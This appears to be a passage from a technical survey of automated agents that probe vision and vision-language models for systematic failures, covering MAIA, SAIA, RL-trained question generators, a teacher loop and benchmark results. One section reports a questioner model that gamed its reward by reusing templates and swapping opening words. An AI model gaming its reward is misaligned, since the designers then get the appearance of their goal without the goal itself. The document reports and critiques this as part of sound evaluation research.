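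MAIA reported that the classifier was likely to misclassify black labradors, which MIT CSAIL describes as a possible bias towards yellow ones. A failure search should produce results like this, because anyone can collect images of black labradors and test the classifier on them.

But the team did not measure how many of MAIA's claims were correct. It gives examples from a selection of ImageNet classes and does not report how often the classifier fails on black labradors compared with labradors in general. Rott Shaham and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary demonstration on the project page, and acknowledge in the paper that it found only broad categories of failure.

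Without failure rates, it is hard to tell what a finding means. A lower score for black labradors could mean that the classifier relies on coat color, but never enough to change its answer. It could also mean that the generator drew some black dogs that looked less like labradors. Gao and colleagues' retest would help with both problems. Here, it would involve collecting new photographs of black and yellow labradors and counting the classifier's mistakes on each.

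The prompt for this search also instructs MAIA to update its hypotheses only when an image produces a higher activation than earlier experiments did. That makes sense for finding what a neuron responds to most, but it could hinder a search for failures, where the images with low scores are often the important ones.

For some classes, such as "flagpole", MAIA found no bias because the scores were similar across the images it tried. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that such a result does not prove the model is unbiased. MAIA chooses which variations to generate, so it can miss a weakness if it never generates an image that would reveal it.

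## SAIA: an agent that tests its own conclusions

MAIA decides when it has enough evidence, and its description isn't tested before the user receives it. In October 2025, Li and colleagues, a team that includes three of MAIA's creators, released SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), which adds such a test. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model uses that conclusion to predict how the tested model will respond to new images. If the predictions are poor, SAIA has to look for a better explanation.

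SAIA studies whole models instead of neurons. The user names a model and an object, such as a vase, and the agent looks for attributes that raise or lower the model's score for that object. Its instructions suggest looking at the setting, the people in the picture, technical factors such as lighting and angle, and any other feature that accompanies the object. The agent answers with a short statement, for example that a dog classifier gives white dogs higher scores. SAIA has nearly the same tools as MAIA and runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now outdated Anthropic model.

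### How the check works

The separate language model reads SAIA's conclusion and writes 20 prompts for pictures of the object. Ten include the attribute named in the conclusion and should produce high-scoring pictures, while the rest leave it out and should produce low-scoring ones. If SAIA has concluded that a vase classifier relies on flowers, the first ten prompts might describe vases of flowers in a kitchen, a church and a shop window, and the other ten might describe empty vases in equally varied places. The places need to vary because if all the flowers were in kitchens, the kitchen could be what raises the score.

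A text-to-image generator makes the pictures, the tested model scores them, and a program compares the average scores of the two groups. If the averages are far enough apart, the run ends. Otherwise, the agent receives the 20 pictures with their prompts and scores, and the ten real images that the tested model scores highest. The instructions attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more willing to abandon it. They tell the agent to pool all the high-scoring pictures from both groups and work out what they have in common. The agent then writes new hypotheses and starts another round of experiments.

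A run can last ten rounds, but most end after two to four. If no conclusion passes the check, SAIA returns the one that best matched the tested model's behaviour, which is usually the latest.

The paper is inconsistent about which model writes the 20 prompts, naming a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one place and OpenAI's GPT-4o in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be a weaker check because the agent runs on the same model, so the two are more likely to overlook the same things.

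### From a classroom to a child

In one example, SAIA concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings, then tested this by comparing pictures of bears in those settings with pictures of bears elsewhere. A conference poster by Li and colleagues shows three pictures from each group. The bears in educational settings scored 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41, an average of 0.64, and the bears elsewhere scored 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44, an average of 0.46. The averages differ in the predicted direction, but the lowest of the six scores came from a bear in an educational setting.

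The agent noted that the highest scores came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear. Classrooms without people scored only moderately, and the setting made little difference when the bear was alone. SAIA therefore replaced "educational settings" with "child interaction" as the hypothesis to test next.

Classrooms often contain children, so the first conclusion was partly right about which pictures would score high, but wrong about why. The team's test set includes a teddy bear detector that relies on a young person being present. This is probably the model in the example, though the paper doesn't say so.

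The poster also describes how SAIA examined a suit detector. SAIA first concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings, but some suits in offices scored low and some suits elsewhere scored high. The agent then tested the camera angle and the wearer's gender, and concluded that the detector relied on the wearer being a man. In the next check, the three pictures shown from the high group scored 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and the three from the low group scored 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17. SAIA stopped there because the two groups' scores were so far apart.

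### The predictiveness score

Li and colleagues compare SAIA with other methods using a predictiveness score, the share of new pictures for which a description correctly predicts a high or low response. As in SAIA's own check, ten pictures should score high and ten should score low. A threshold divides the tested model's actual scores into high and low.

Suppose the description is that a classifier relies on tea to recognise lemons, and any score above 0.5 counts as high. Eight of the ten lemons with tea score high, and so do three of the ten without tea. The description is right about eight pictures in the first group and seven in the second, so its predictiveness score is 15/20, or 0.75.

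A useless description would score about 0.5 on average and would reach 0.75 or more by luck about 2% of the time. The best of ten useless descriptions would do so about 19% of the time. A method that tries many descriptions and keeps the highest-scoring one therefore has an advantage, even if none of them is right.

The score also doesn't measure how strong an effect is. If tea raises the score for "lemon" from 0.49 to 0.51 in every picture, the description gets a perfect 1.0, the same as if tea raised it from 0.05 to 0.95.

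### Models with planted weaknesses

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known weaknesses, much like MAIA's synthetic neurons. Each combines two existing models. Grounding DINO finds an object from a written phrase and gives it a score, and a second model checks for the planted attribute. The second model is usually SigLIP, which matches images with text as CLIP does, but for age and gender it is FairFace, which estimates both from faces.

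For example, a bird detector that relies on beaches outputs a random number between 0 and 0.1 if Grounding DINO finds no bird. If Grounding DINO finds a bird and SigLIP detects a beach, the detector outputs Grounding DINO's full score. If there is a bird but no beach, it reduces that score by an amount that depends on a number, α.

The paper contradicts itself about α. It states that the score is multiplied by α and also that a higher α means stronger reliance. These can't both be true, because multiplying by 0.9 would leave most of the score in place. Appendix B.2 supports the second statement, since the models' accuracy collapses as α rises. (One line there describes α = 1 as "no discount", probably a slip for α = 0.) The poster gives the formula

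score without the attribute = (1 − α) × full score

α is the share of the score that the model loses. If Grounding DINO gives a bird 0.89, the bird scores 0.445 away from the beach when α is 0.5, and 0.089 when α is 0.9. A score of 0.089 is within the range for pictures with no bird, so at that setting the model effectively can't detect birds away from beaches. This is a much cruder weakness than most real models are likely to have.

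The appendix lists these models:

| Planted attribute | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 25 | Bus detector that relies on red |
| Material of the object | 6 | Bench detector that relies on wood |
| Setting | 33 | Bird detector that relies on beaches |
| State of the object | 7 | Vase detector that relies on flowers |
| Person's age or gender, following a stereotype | 30 | Apron detector that relies on a woman |
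| Person's age or gender, against the stereotype | 30 | Apron detector that relies on a man |

The list adds up to 131, one more than the total in the paper. The 18 kinds of reliance are five colours, two materials, six settings, one category for the object's state, and four for young, old, male and female. Nearly half the models depend on a person's age or gender, so how well a method finds these dependencies strongly affects its average result.

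### SAIA against the other methods

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first is a one-pass method modelled on MILAN. The second is a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and Claude model as SAIA but without the check. The third runs ten such agents independently and keeps the description with the highest predictiveness score. The team also scored the true description of each planted weakness to show what a correct answer would score.

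With α at either 0.9 or 0.5, SAIA's average predictiveness score rose over successive rounds, ended above all three alternatives, and approached the score of the true descriptions. SAIA needed more rounds for the weaker reliance, and its early results there were more erratic. Li and colleagues plot these results as curves without exact values, so the size of the lead is hard to state.

This measure also favours SAIA, because the agent keeps revising its conclusion until it passes a very similar test. The MILAN-style method and the single agent each produce one description without revising it. A fairer comparison uses the true descriptions. For each model, GPT-4 read the true description, SAIA's answer and a rival's, and chose the answer closer in meaning to the truth. It did this ten times for each pair.

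With α at 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's answer in 59% to 62% of trials, depending on the rival, give or take two or three percentage points. With α at 0.5, it chose SAIA's answer less often. A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would choose SAIA's half the time, so a result around 60% is a real but modest lead. SAIA would get 60% if, for example, the two answers were equally good for 80% of the models and SAIA's was better for the other 20%.

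GPT-4 preferred SAIA over the one-pass method about as often as it preferred SAIA over the single agent or the best of ten. This suggests a MAIA-style agent's experiments added little on these models unless the agent also had to check its conclusion. However, GPT-4 never compared the three alternatives with one another.

### Refining and resampling

SAIA did better on both measures than the best of the ten independent agents, even though it usually stopped after two to four rounds. This suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from having several attempts, which often helps even an agent that learns nothing between them. Luck in the predictiveness score can't easily explain the result either, because choosing the best of ten benefits more from luck than stopping after three rounds does.

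The teddy bear example suggests why resampling is less effective. All ten agents use the same language model and can look at the same high-scoring photographs. If those photographs show bears in classrooms, many of the agents may settle on classrooms as the explanation, and choosing the best answer can't produce an idea that none of them had. After a failed check, however, SAIA has pictures of classrooms without children, and their moderate scores count against that explanation.

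The comparison doesn't show which part of the feedback helps. SAIA learns that its conclusion failed, but it also receives 20 more scored pictures, whereas the independent agents don't share theirs with one another. A further test could separate these effects by giving other agents 20 scored pictures unrelated to their conclusions before they answer. If they did as well as SAIA, the benefit would come from having more data.

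The one-pass baseline could be stronger, too. It receives only the highest-scoring images, whereas the one-pass system of Haklay and colleagues also received experimental results. A similar baseline for vision models would show how much SAIA gains from choosing its own experiments.

Li and colleagues also used CLIP's text embeddings to measure how similar SAIA's hypotheses were to one another, as evidence that it considers many explanations. Hypotheses for the same model had an average similarity of 0.073, compared with 0.094 among the true descriptions of all the models. This is surprising because the hypotheses for one model all concern the same object, while the true descriptions cover dozens of objects. But varied wording doesn't show that the agent tried the right ideas, and the predictiveness scores are better evidence of that.

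### When two attributes matter

A real model may rely on more than one attribute, so Li and colleagues built ten more models to test this case, using five pairs of attributes: a red bus in a city, a tie on a man in an office, a wooden bench on a beach, a vase with flowers at home, and an apron on a woman in a kitchen. For each pair, one model gives a full score only if both attributes are present, and the other gives a full score if either is present.

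| Models tested | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five that need both attributes | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Five that need both attributes | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Five that need either attribute | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Five that need either attribute | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA's check helps with the first kind of model because a description that names only one attribute leads to wrong predictions. If SAIA concludes that a bench detector relies on wood, it will predict a high score for a wooden bench in a city. The detector's low score shows that the description is incomplete.

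The second kind is harder because each attribute can hide the effect of the other. Suppose Grounding DINO gives every bench 0.80 and α is 0.9:

| Picture | Needs both attributes | Needs either attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden bench on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Metal bench on a beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Wooden bench in a city | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal bench in a city | 0.08 | 0.08 |

An agent that starts with a wooden bench on a beach and changes one thing at a time will see no effect in the last column. The score falls only when the agent changes the material and the setting together.

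The check may miss an incomplete answer in this case. If SAIA concludes that the detector relies on wood, all ten wooden benches will score high. Of the ten benches made of other materials, perhaps one will be on a beach and score high too. The description would then be right about 19 of the 20 pictures, and SAIA would stop without discovering that a beach also raises the score.

SAIA found neither attribute in three of its four failures on these models, so Li and colleagues' suggestion that it stops once it has found one can explain only the remaining failure. Another of their observations fits the other three better. For the bench detector, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so this is the same kind of error as confusing classrooms with children, but here the check didn't correct it.

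There are only five models of each kind, so these results are rough. Four successes against none is reasonable evidence that SAIA is better when both attributes are necessary, but one success against none is almost no evidence. The team proposes organising the experiments as a tree, so that the agent has to keep looking for other attributes after finding the first.

### Reliances that go against stereotypes

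SAIA's predictiveness scores were lower for models that reverse a stereotype, such as an apron detector that relies on a man, than for the stereotypical versions, though the scores still rose with more rounds. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's prior assumptions, which can limit the hypotheses it considers and lead it to accept the expected answer too easily. The image generator can add to the problem because it almost always drew a man when the prompt asked for a person wearing a tie.

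SAIA's success on these models shows it can do more than repeat common stereotypes. But many of the reversed pairs are familiar from everyday life, such as a woman with a laptop or a man with an umbrella. A real model might rely on something stranger, like the beads that made a VLM report a leopard in *DASH*, and the reversed pairs don't test whether SAIA would propose such a cue.

### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

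Li and colleagues also used SAIA on two real models, CLIP's image encoder and the detector YOLOv8. They scored CLIP by how closely an image matched a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA found that CLIP relies on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, just as it relies on classrooms to recognise teachers. It also concluded that YOLOv8 favours bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

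According to the paper's summary, YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. According to the poster, it relies on "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", which includes the pedestrian's pose as well as the place. The published scores don't show how much each contributes. The difference matters to a company testing a driving system, because a detector that relies on crosswalks may miss people who cross elsewhere, while one that relies on pose may miss even people standing at a crosswalk.

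The team then collected real photographs with and without each attribute. Each cell in this table gives the average score with the attribute, then the average without it.

| Model and object | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
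| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

On real photographs, all five differences are in the predicted direction. Li and colleagues consider this strong support for SAIA's findings, but they don't report how many photographs they used or how much the scores varied. The difference of 0.01 for wine glasses could easily be due to chance. For all three CLIP objects, the gap is smaller on real photographs than on generated images.

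The gaps for YOLOv8 are much larger on real photographs than on generated images, which is a reason for caution. On generated images, changing the pose lowered the biker score only from 0.35 to 0.32, so pose alone seems unlikely to explain the drop from 0.18 to 0.03 on photographs. People away from crosswalks may also be smaller, farther from the camera or partly hidden in photographs, which is probably less common in generated images.

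### Whether the findings are failures

Relying on an attribute causes an error only when it changes the model's answer. The drop in CLIP's teacher score from 0.25 to 0.23 would change the answer only if another label, such as "lawyer", scored between those two scores. Li and colleagues measured only the score for the correct label, so their results can't show how often this happens.

Using the background can also be sensible. A photograph of a teacher in ordinary clothes may give no sign of the person's job unless it shows a classroom. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) accounts for this by defining a feature as spurious if the model relies on it even though it rarely appears with the object in varied collections of images. By that definition, a classroom would probably not be a spurious feature for recognising teachers, because the two often appear together.

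The paper's method applies this definition automatically, without generating test images. It measures how strongly the concepts inside a vision model influence one another, and compares this with how often the concepts appear together in images from three datasets. It found spurious correlations for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in an ImageNet classifier. The method needs access to the model's internals, whereas SAIA needs only the model's scores and can therefore also test a commercial model whose scores are available but whose internals are private.

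Li and colleagues leave users to decide whether a reliance is harmful. The pedestrian result is the most worrying of the five, because a detector reports an object only if its score is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector would report a pedestrian who scores 0.49 and miss one who scores 0.07. These scores are group averages, so some pedestrians in each group may be on the other side of the threshold.

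To establish a systematic failure, the team would need to count how many pedestrians YOLOv8 misses in each group, using photographs in which the pedestrians are equally large, visible and well lit. Editing the crosswalk out of a photograph while leaving the person unchanged would help show whether the crosswalk is the cause. Changing only the person's pose would separate the effect of the pose from that of the crosswalk, the two parts of SAIA's description.

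### Related work in 2026

SAIA doesn't seem to have a direct successor yet. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites SAIA but develops a different way of explaining vision models. The version of MAIA in *AnyBottle* still stops when it is confident in its answer or reaches its round limit.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a loop closer to SAIA's, in which an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature inside a language model and repeatedly tests them with targeted prompts. A second loop searches for features to explain. SAIA has no such loop, so someone using it to test a vision model with thousands of categories must decide which ones to investigate.

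## Loops that question vision-language models

SAIA can study a vase detector by changing only the picture, because the detector always does the same task. A VLM's task depends on the question, so a tester can vary both the picture and the question. Given a single street photograph, a VLM may count the cars correctly but misread a sign or get the color of the traffic light wrong.

### Telling the picture from the question

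If a tester changes the picture and the question at once, it is hard to tell which change caused a mistake. VLTest, the tool by Duan and colleagues, therefore runs four tests: the original picture and question, each change alone, and both changes together. In one example, they slightly altered the shading in a photograph of brown doughnuts and reworded the question from "What color are the donuts?" to "Which color do these donuts have?"

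| | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | brown | brown |
| Altered shading | brown | yellow |

The model handled either change alone but failed when they were combined, so a tester who only edited pictures or only reworded questions would have missed this failure.

The new shading and the new wording can cause a mistake together without interacting, because their separate effects can add up. Suppose the right answer starts with a lead of 1.0 over the wrong one in the model's internal scores. The new shading alone cuts the lead to 0.4, and the new wording alone cuts it to 0.5. Together they reduce it by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which puts the wrong answer ahead. Where Duan and colleagues could read the scores, adding the separate effects predicted 83.5% of the failures that needed both changes.

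VLTest makes little use of feedback. It produces the edits and rewordings with fixed procedures, and uses the results of the single changes only to decide which combinations to try first. Two other systems from 2026 use the tested model's answers to write new questions, without changing the pictures.

### A questioner that learns from the answers

Jain and colleagues use three VLMs. The questioner writes two questions about a photograph, and the tested model answers them. The verifier first decides whether each question is valid, meaning that it is grammatical, asks one thing, can't be answered without the photograph and has one clear answer. It then decides whether the tested model answered correctly.

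Only the questioner learns. It does so by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The reward for a question is

reward = a × (d + r) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one, C is 1 if the tested model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and a and b are fixed weights. The other two terms reward variety:

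- d is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier question about the same photograph that the tested model got wrong.
- r is 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of stored questions, across all photographs, with the same two-token opening, such as "How many".

Suppose a valid question has a similarity of 0.7 to the nearest past failure, and its opening has come up four times before. Then d is 0.3 and r is 1/5, or 0.2. The reward is 0.5a if the tested model answers wrongly and zero if it answers correctly. An invalid question receives a penalty of b whatever the answer.

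An unused question opening gets an r of 1, while one used 99 times gets 0.01. The questioner can still benefit from another "How many" question if it asks about something new in the photograph, but it benefits more from an opening it has rarely used.

The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several attempts at the same photograph. If four attempts receive rewards of 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0, the average is 0.2, so the update makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. When every attempt at a photograph receives the same reward, the questioner gets no training signal from it.

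During training, the questions become longer and less direct. Early ones name an object and ask about its number or type. Later ones describe the object, for example as a "surface sprinkled with granular elements", and ask about its texture or shape. Questions about quantities are common at first but become rarer, while questions about anomalies appear late. Jain and colleagues see this as a curriculum, in which the questioner moves on to subtler weaknesses after exhausting the obvious ones.

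A model may see a surface well but fail to work out that the question refers to it. Asking about the same object in plain words would show whether the wording caused the failure, much as VLTest tests each change separately. Jain and colleagues also praise a question that seems to break their own rule that the verifier should reject questions combining several steps. It asks for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and "south-west" of a stop sign.

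### How much the training helps

In the main experiment, the questioner and the tested model were both copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM from Alibaba. The experiment used 1,000 everyday photographs from COCO, a standard image dataset. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, judged the final questions and answers.

Jain and colleagues compared their method with four others. The first is the same questioner without any training. The second is a questioner fine-tuned on questions from existing tests of VLM weaknesses. The third, expert iteration, trains the questioner for five rounds on those of its own questions that the tested model got wrong. The fourth, a 2024 method called ConMe, prompts a questioner to write a second set of questions after it receives the tested model's first answers, but never changes the questioner's parameters.

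The third column below multiplies the first two to give the number of valid failures per 100 questions asked.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Failure rate on valid questions | Valid failures per 100 questions | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 27 | 109 |
| Fine-tuned on existing tests | 83.9% | 37.0% | 31 | 99 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 34 | 103 |
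| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 31 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 40 | 126 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 44 | 109 |

Reinforcement learning finds more failures for the same number of questions. Among the other methods, ConMe has the highest failure rate, but nearly a quarter of its questions are invalid, so expert iteration produces more usable failures. The gain from reinforcement learning also extends beyond a few easy targets, since the failure rate averaged over skills with more than 100 questions was 48.3%, compared with 40.4% for ConMe.

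These figures depend on Gemini's judgement. Jain and colleagues had five people check each of 2,000 verdicts on validity and 1,200 on failure. They agreed with Gemini on 80% of the validity verdicts and 75% of the failure verdicts. A 25% disagreement rate is large next to the eight-point gap between reinforcement learning and ConMe. The ranking still holds if Gemini makes the same kinds of mistake with every method, but it may make more of them on long, indirect questions, which the trained questioner writes most. Jain and colleagues say their human study confirms that the gains reflect real failures.

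### What happens without a reward for variety

The highest failure rate in the paper came from a questioner that had learned something much less useful. Jain and colleagues retrained it with parts of the reward removed:

| Variety terms in the reward | Failure rate | Variety of openings | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |
| d only | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| d and r | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |

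Without the variety terms, the questioner kept reusing a few question templates that the tested model handled badly. Jain and colleagues give "How many..." as an example. This is reward hacking, because the questioner earned a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. It covered about as many skills as the untrained questioner. A hundred wrong counts may amount to a single finding, so the rate at which a prober finds failures is a poor measure of its usefulness unless the failures are also varied.

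The questioner also exploited a weaker version of the rule, in which r depended on only the first token of the opening. It swapped "What" for "How" and kept the rest of the question much the same. The failure rate was 64.0% and the variety of openings was again 0.16. This trick no longer worked with two-token openings.

The score for variety of openings measures almost exactly what r rewards, so its rise from 0.19 to 0.53 mostly shows that the training worked as intended. The number of skills is better evidence of a wider search, because skills aren't part of the reward.

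### What the skill counts measure

A VLM lists the skills that each valid question requires. A clustering program then merges thousands of these labels from all the methods into one shared list. A skill counts towards a method's total only if more than 20 of that method's questions require it.

The 126 skills are therefore those that the questions required, including any at which the tested model did well. The paper's conclusion treats the increase from 109 to 126 as 16% more failures, but it is 16% more skills tested. The total also rose with the number of questions, from 78 with one question per photograph to 126 with two and 137 with four, probably in part because more questions push more skills past the threshold of 20.

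An earlier version of the paper reported 36 novel failure modes. The current version lists 11 skills that only the questioners trained by reinforcement learning covered. They include spotting damage, where the tested model failed 51.0% of the time, and judging how connectors join, where it failed 54.6% of the time. In both versions, "novel" means only that the other methods in the comparison didn't cover these skills, so VLMs' weakness at them may already have been known.

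The other methods covered six skills that reinforcement learning missed, such as detecting clouds. Jain and colleagues point out that the tested model failed only 27.6% of questions on those six, compared with 50.4% on the 11. But their questioner draws more wrong answers from the model on nearly everything. Its overall rate is 47.6%, so the 11 skills are about as hard for the model as the rest of what the questioner asks.

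The questioner trained by reinforcement learning may not have missed all six skills. One of them is recognising user interfaces, and elsewhere the paper gives a 56.6% failure rate on that skill for the same questioner and tested model. The questioner may have asked about user interfaces fewer than 21 times, which would put the skill below the threshold.

### Stronger questioners and stronger tested models

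Jain and colleagues repeated the training with a larger questioner and two more capable tested models. The table cells show the failure rate on valid questions.

| Tested model | 3B questioner | 7B questioner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.4% | 39.0% |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Jain and colleagues write that the larger models they tested consistently fail less, but with the 7B questioner, the 7B model failed more than the 3B one. The clear drop in failures came with Qwen3-VL-8B, which is only slightly larger than the 7B model but belongs to a newer generation, so better training may explain the drop. All three are small, so the results are little guide to how often the trained questioner could make a leading model fail.

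Some weaknesses persisted across the three models. With the 3B questioner, the failure rate for recognising signs was 57.5%, 49.2% and 49.9%, while the rate for detecting fine differences fell from 58.2% to 44.4% and then to 12.2%. A developer choosing between these models would learn more from this breakdown than from the overall rates.

The rates also depend heavily on which questioner writes the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 23.5% of the 3B questioner's questions about user interfaces and 50.0% of the 7B questioner's. Both questioners had learned to write questions the model would get wrong, so neither figure measures its failure rate on user interfaces in general. To establish a systematic failure, someone would have to test the model on new questions about user interfaces, written without the trained questioner, and find that it still failed unusually often. AdaVision's topics were retested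 in a similar way on fresh images, but these skills have not been.

### A teacher with a written list of weaknesses

The second system is the loop from *VisionPsy-Nano*, in which a teacher model keeps a written list of a small VLM's weaknesses. Tether, the company behind the September 2026 paper, built the loop to improve its own 460-million-parameter VLM for phones. The teacher is a much larger VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, whose parameters stay fixed while the list of weaknesses in its prompt changes.

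The developers wrote the first 13 entries in the list after comparing the small model's errors with those of similar models and reading its failed answers. These entries included misreading dense numbers, confusing left and right, and repeating a phrase until reaching the output limit.

Each round has four steps:

1. *Plan.* For each of 21 pictures, the teacher sees the picture, a reference question with its answer, and a summary of the list. It writes up to four new questions. With each one it records the expected answer, the kind of person who might ask it and the weakness it is meant to expose.
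2. *Answer.* The small model answers each question as it would in normal use.
3. *Judge.* The teacher looks at the picture again and marks each answer as a pass, a partial pass or a fail, with a severity from 1 to 5. An answer that gets stuck repeating itself always receives a 5, even if it began correctly.
4. *Reflect.* The teacher receives the list and the 40 most recent failures, and rewrites the whole list. It can merge entries, change their descriptions or severity, and add new ones.

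The next round's questions draw on the revised list. The teacher is instructed to test known weak spots again instead of asking general questions, which makes the questions harder but also ties them to what is already on the list.

### Choosing which pictures to use

The pictures come from 52 datasets. A formula decides how often to draw from each one, balancing exploration against exploitation much as Bayesian optimisation does. The chance of choosing source *s* is proportional to

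ε / |S| + (1 − ε) × r_s

|S| is the number of sources, r_s is the small model's failure rate so far on source *s*, and ε is 0.35. Suppose there are only two sources, charts with a failure rate of 80% and street photographs with a failure rate of 20%. Charts get 0.175 + 0.65 × 0.8, or 0.695, and photographs get 0.175 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 0.305. The loop would therefore take about 70% of its pictures from the charts. If the small model began to do better on charts, their share would fall.

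The paper calls ε a "fixed exploration fraction", which suggests that 35% of draws ignore the failure rates. That is true in the example because the two failure rates happen to add up to 1. With 52 sources, the first term is only 0.35/52, or about 0.007, while the second term is 0.52 for a source with a failure rate of 80%. If the program uses the formula as printed, exploration accounts for only one or two draws in 100, and the program would rarely draw again from a source on which the small model did well at first. If the program first scales the failure rates to add up to 1, the fraction is 35% as described.

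### What the teacher found

Over 300 rounds, the teacher graded 17,811 answers. It failed 69.8% of them outright and gave a partial pass to another 8.5%. *VisionPsy-Nano* attributes the combined rate of 78.3% directly to aiming at weak spots and says uniform sampling would produce a very different result, but the company reports no run with uniform sampling.

The choice of sources may have contributed little to the high failure rate. If the small model failed 90% of questions on half the sources and 60% on the rest, uniform sampling would give a failure rate of 75%, and sampling in proportion to failure would give 78%. The list of weaknesses may matter more, since it shapes every question. The high rate could also be the result of a 27-billion-parameter model writing hard questions for one about a sixtieth of its size.

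The 24 entries that the teacher added to the list include these:

| Round | New entry | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invents visual content and text | 5 |
| 3 | Fails to read Chinese and other complex scripts | 5 |
| 41 | Misreads stem-and-leaf plots | 5 |
| 41 | Answers simple arithmetic with gibberish | 5 |
| 48 | Misaligns table rows and columns when reading text | 5 |
| 51 | Writes invalid JSON, a structured data format | 4 |

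The stem-and-leaf entry is a good failure hypothesis because anyone can collect more of these plots, ask the model about them and count the mistakes. The entry "Invents visual content and text" describes the mistake but not the inputs that cause it, so nobody could gather new pictures to test it. The severity scores don't help much in choosing between entries, because 20 of the 24 have the maximum score. The published list gives no failure rates.

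Eight of the 24 entries fall into seven categories that contain none of the developers' 13 entries. The developers had mentioned three of these behaviours, including counting, within broader entries, but their list omitted the other four, including refusals and gaps in world knowledge. This is good evidence that the teacher could go beyond what its developers had written down, though a refusal would hardly surprise experienced testers of small VLMs.

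One of the original entries was a suspected weakness in geometry and multi-step mathematics. The teacher never asked a question aimed at it, so the loop did not test that hypothesis. *VisionPsy-Nano* nevertheless says the evidence did not support it. A person reading only the final list could easily mistake the untested hypothesis for a refuted one.

The teacher also writes the questions, supplies the expected answers and grades the results. According to the paper, the loop can't find failures that the teacher can't detect. The paper doesn't report how often people agree with the teacher's verdicts. It is a company's account of its own model and repairs, so an outside check would be especially useful.

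There is some evidence that the diagnosis was useful for training. Tether fine-tuned some copies of the model on examples aimed at the failures and others on the same number of random examples. On reading documents and text, the best copy trained on targeted examples scored 72.5, compared with 70.3 for the best trained on random examples and 70.9 for the model before fine-tuning. In the other three areas, the gap between the two groups was 0.1 to 0.7 points. The targeted examples also drew on errors Tether had found by running the model on data it already had, so the gain can't be credited to the teacher's questions alone.

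### Generating tests without feedback

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also describes a fixed procedure for producing hard tests for VLMs. A person writes a description of what to test, and GPT-5.4 turns it into detailed specifications. Image models generate or edit the pictures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash tries to answer the questions. The program discards the questions Gemini answers correctly. People then check what remains, correcting questions and repairing faulty pictures where they can.

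This is an open loop, since Gemini's mistakes determine which tests are kept but not which ones GPT-5.4 writes next. If Gemini kept failing on chairs, the procedure would not lead GPT-5.4 to write more questions about furniture.

Lan and colleagues used it to test whether VLMs report what is in a picture or what would normally be there. The resulting benchmark has 600 pictures and 1,000 questions in four parts. The Context pictures show an unexpected object in a familiar scene, such as a toaster where a laboratory would have a microscope. The Texture pictures show objects made of the wrong material, such as a furry mug, and the Attribute pictures show objects with the wrong number of parts, such as a five-legged chair. The Language questions are about something the picture doesn't show, such as the contents of a closed box, and the right answer is "unknown".

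The table shows the percentage of cases that six models got right in July 2026. Newer models have come out since.

| Model | Context | Texture | Attribute | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 58 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 17 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 52 | 26 | 11 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 18.0 |
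| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 17.8 |

In the first two parts, each case has an original and an edited picture, with two yes-or-no questions about each, and a model passes only if it answers all four correctly. A model that answered 85% of the questions correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only 52% of cases. But this strict scoring can't explain the Context results, because random guessing would pass about 6% of cases, and four of the six models did worse.

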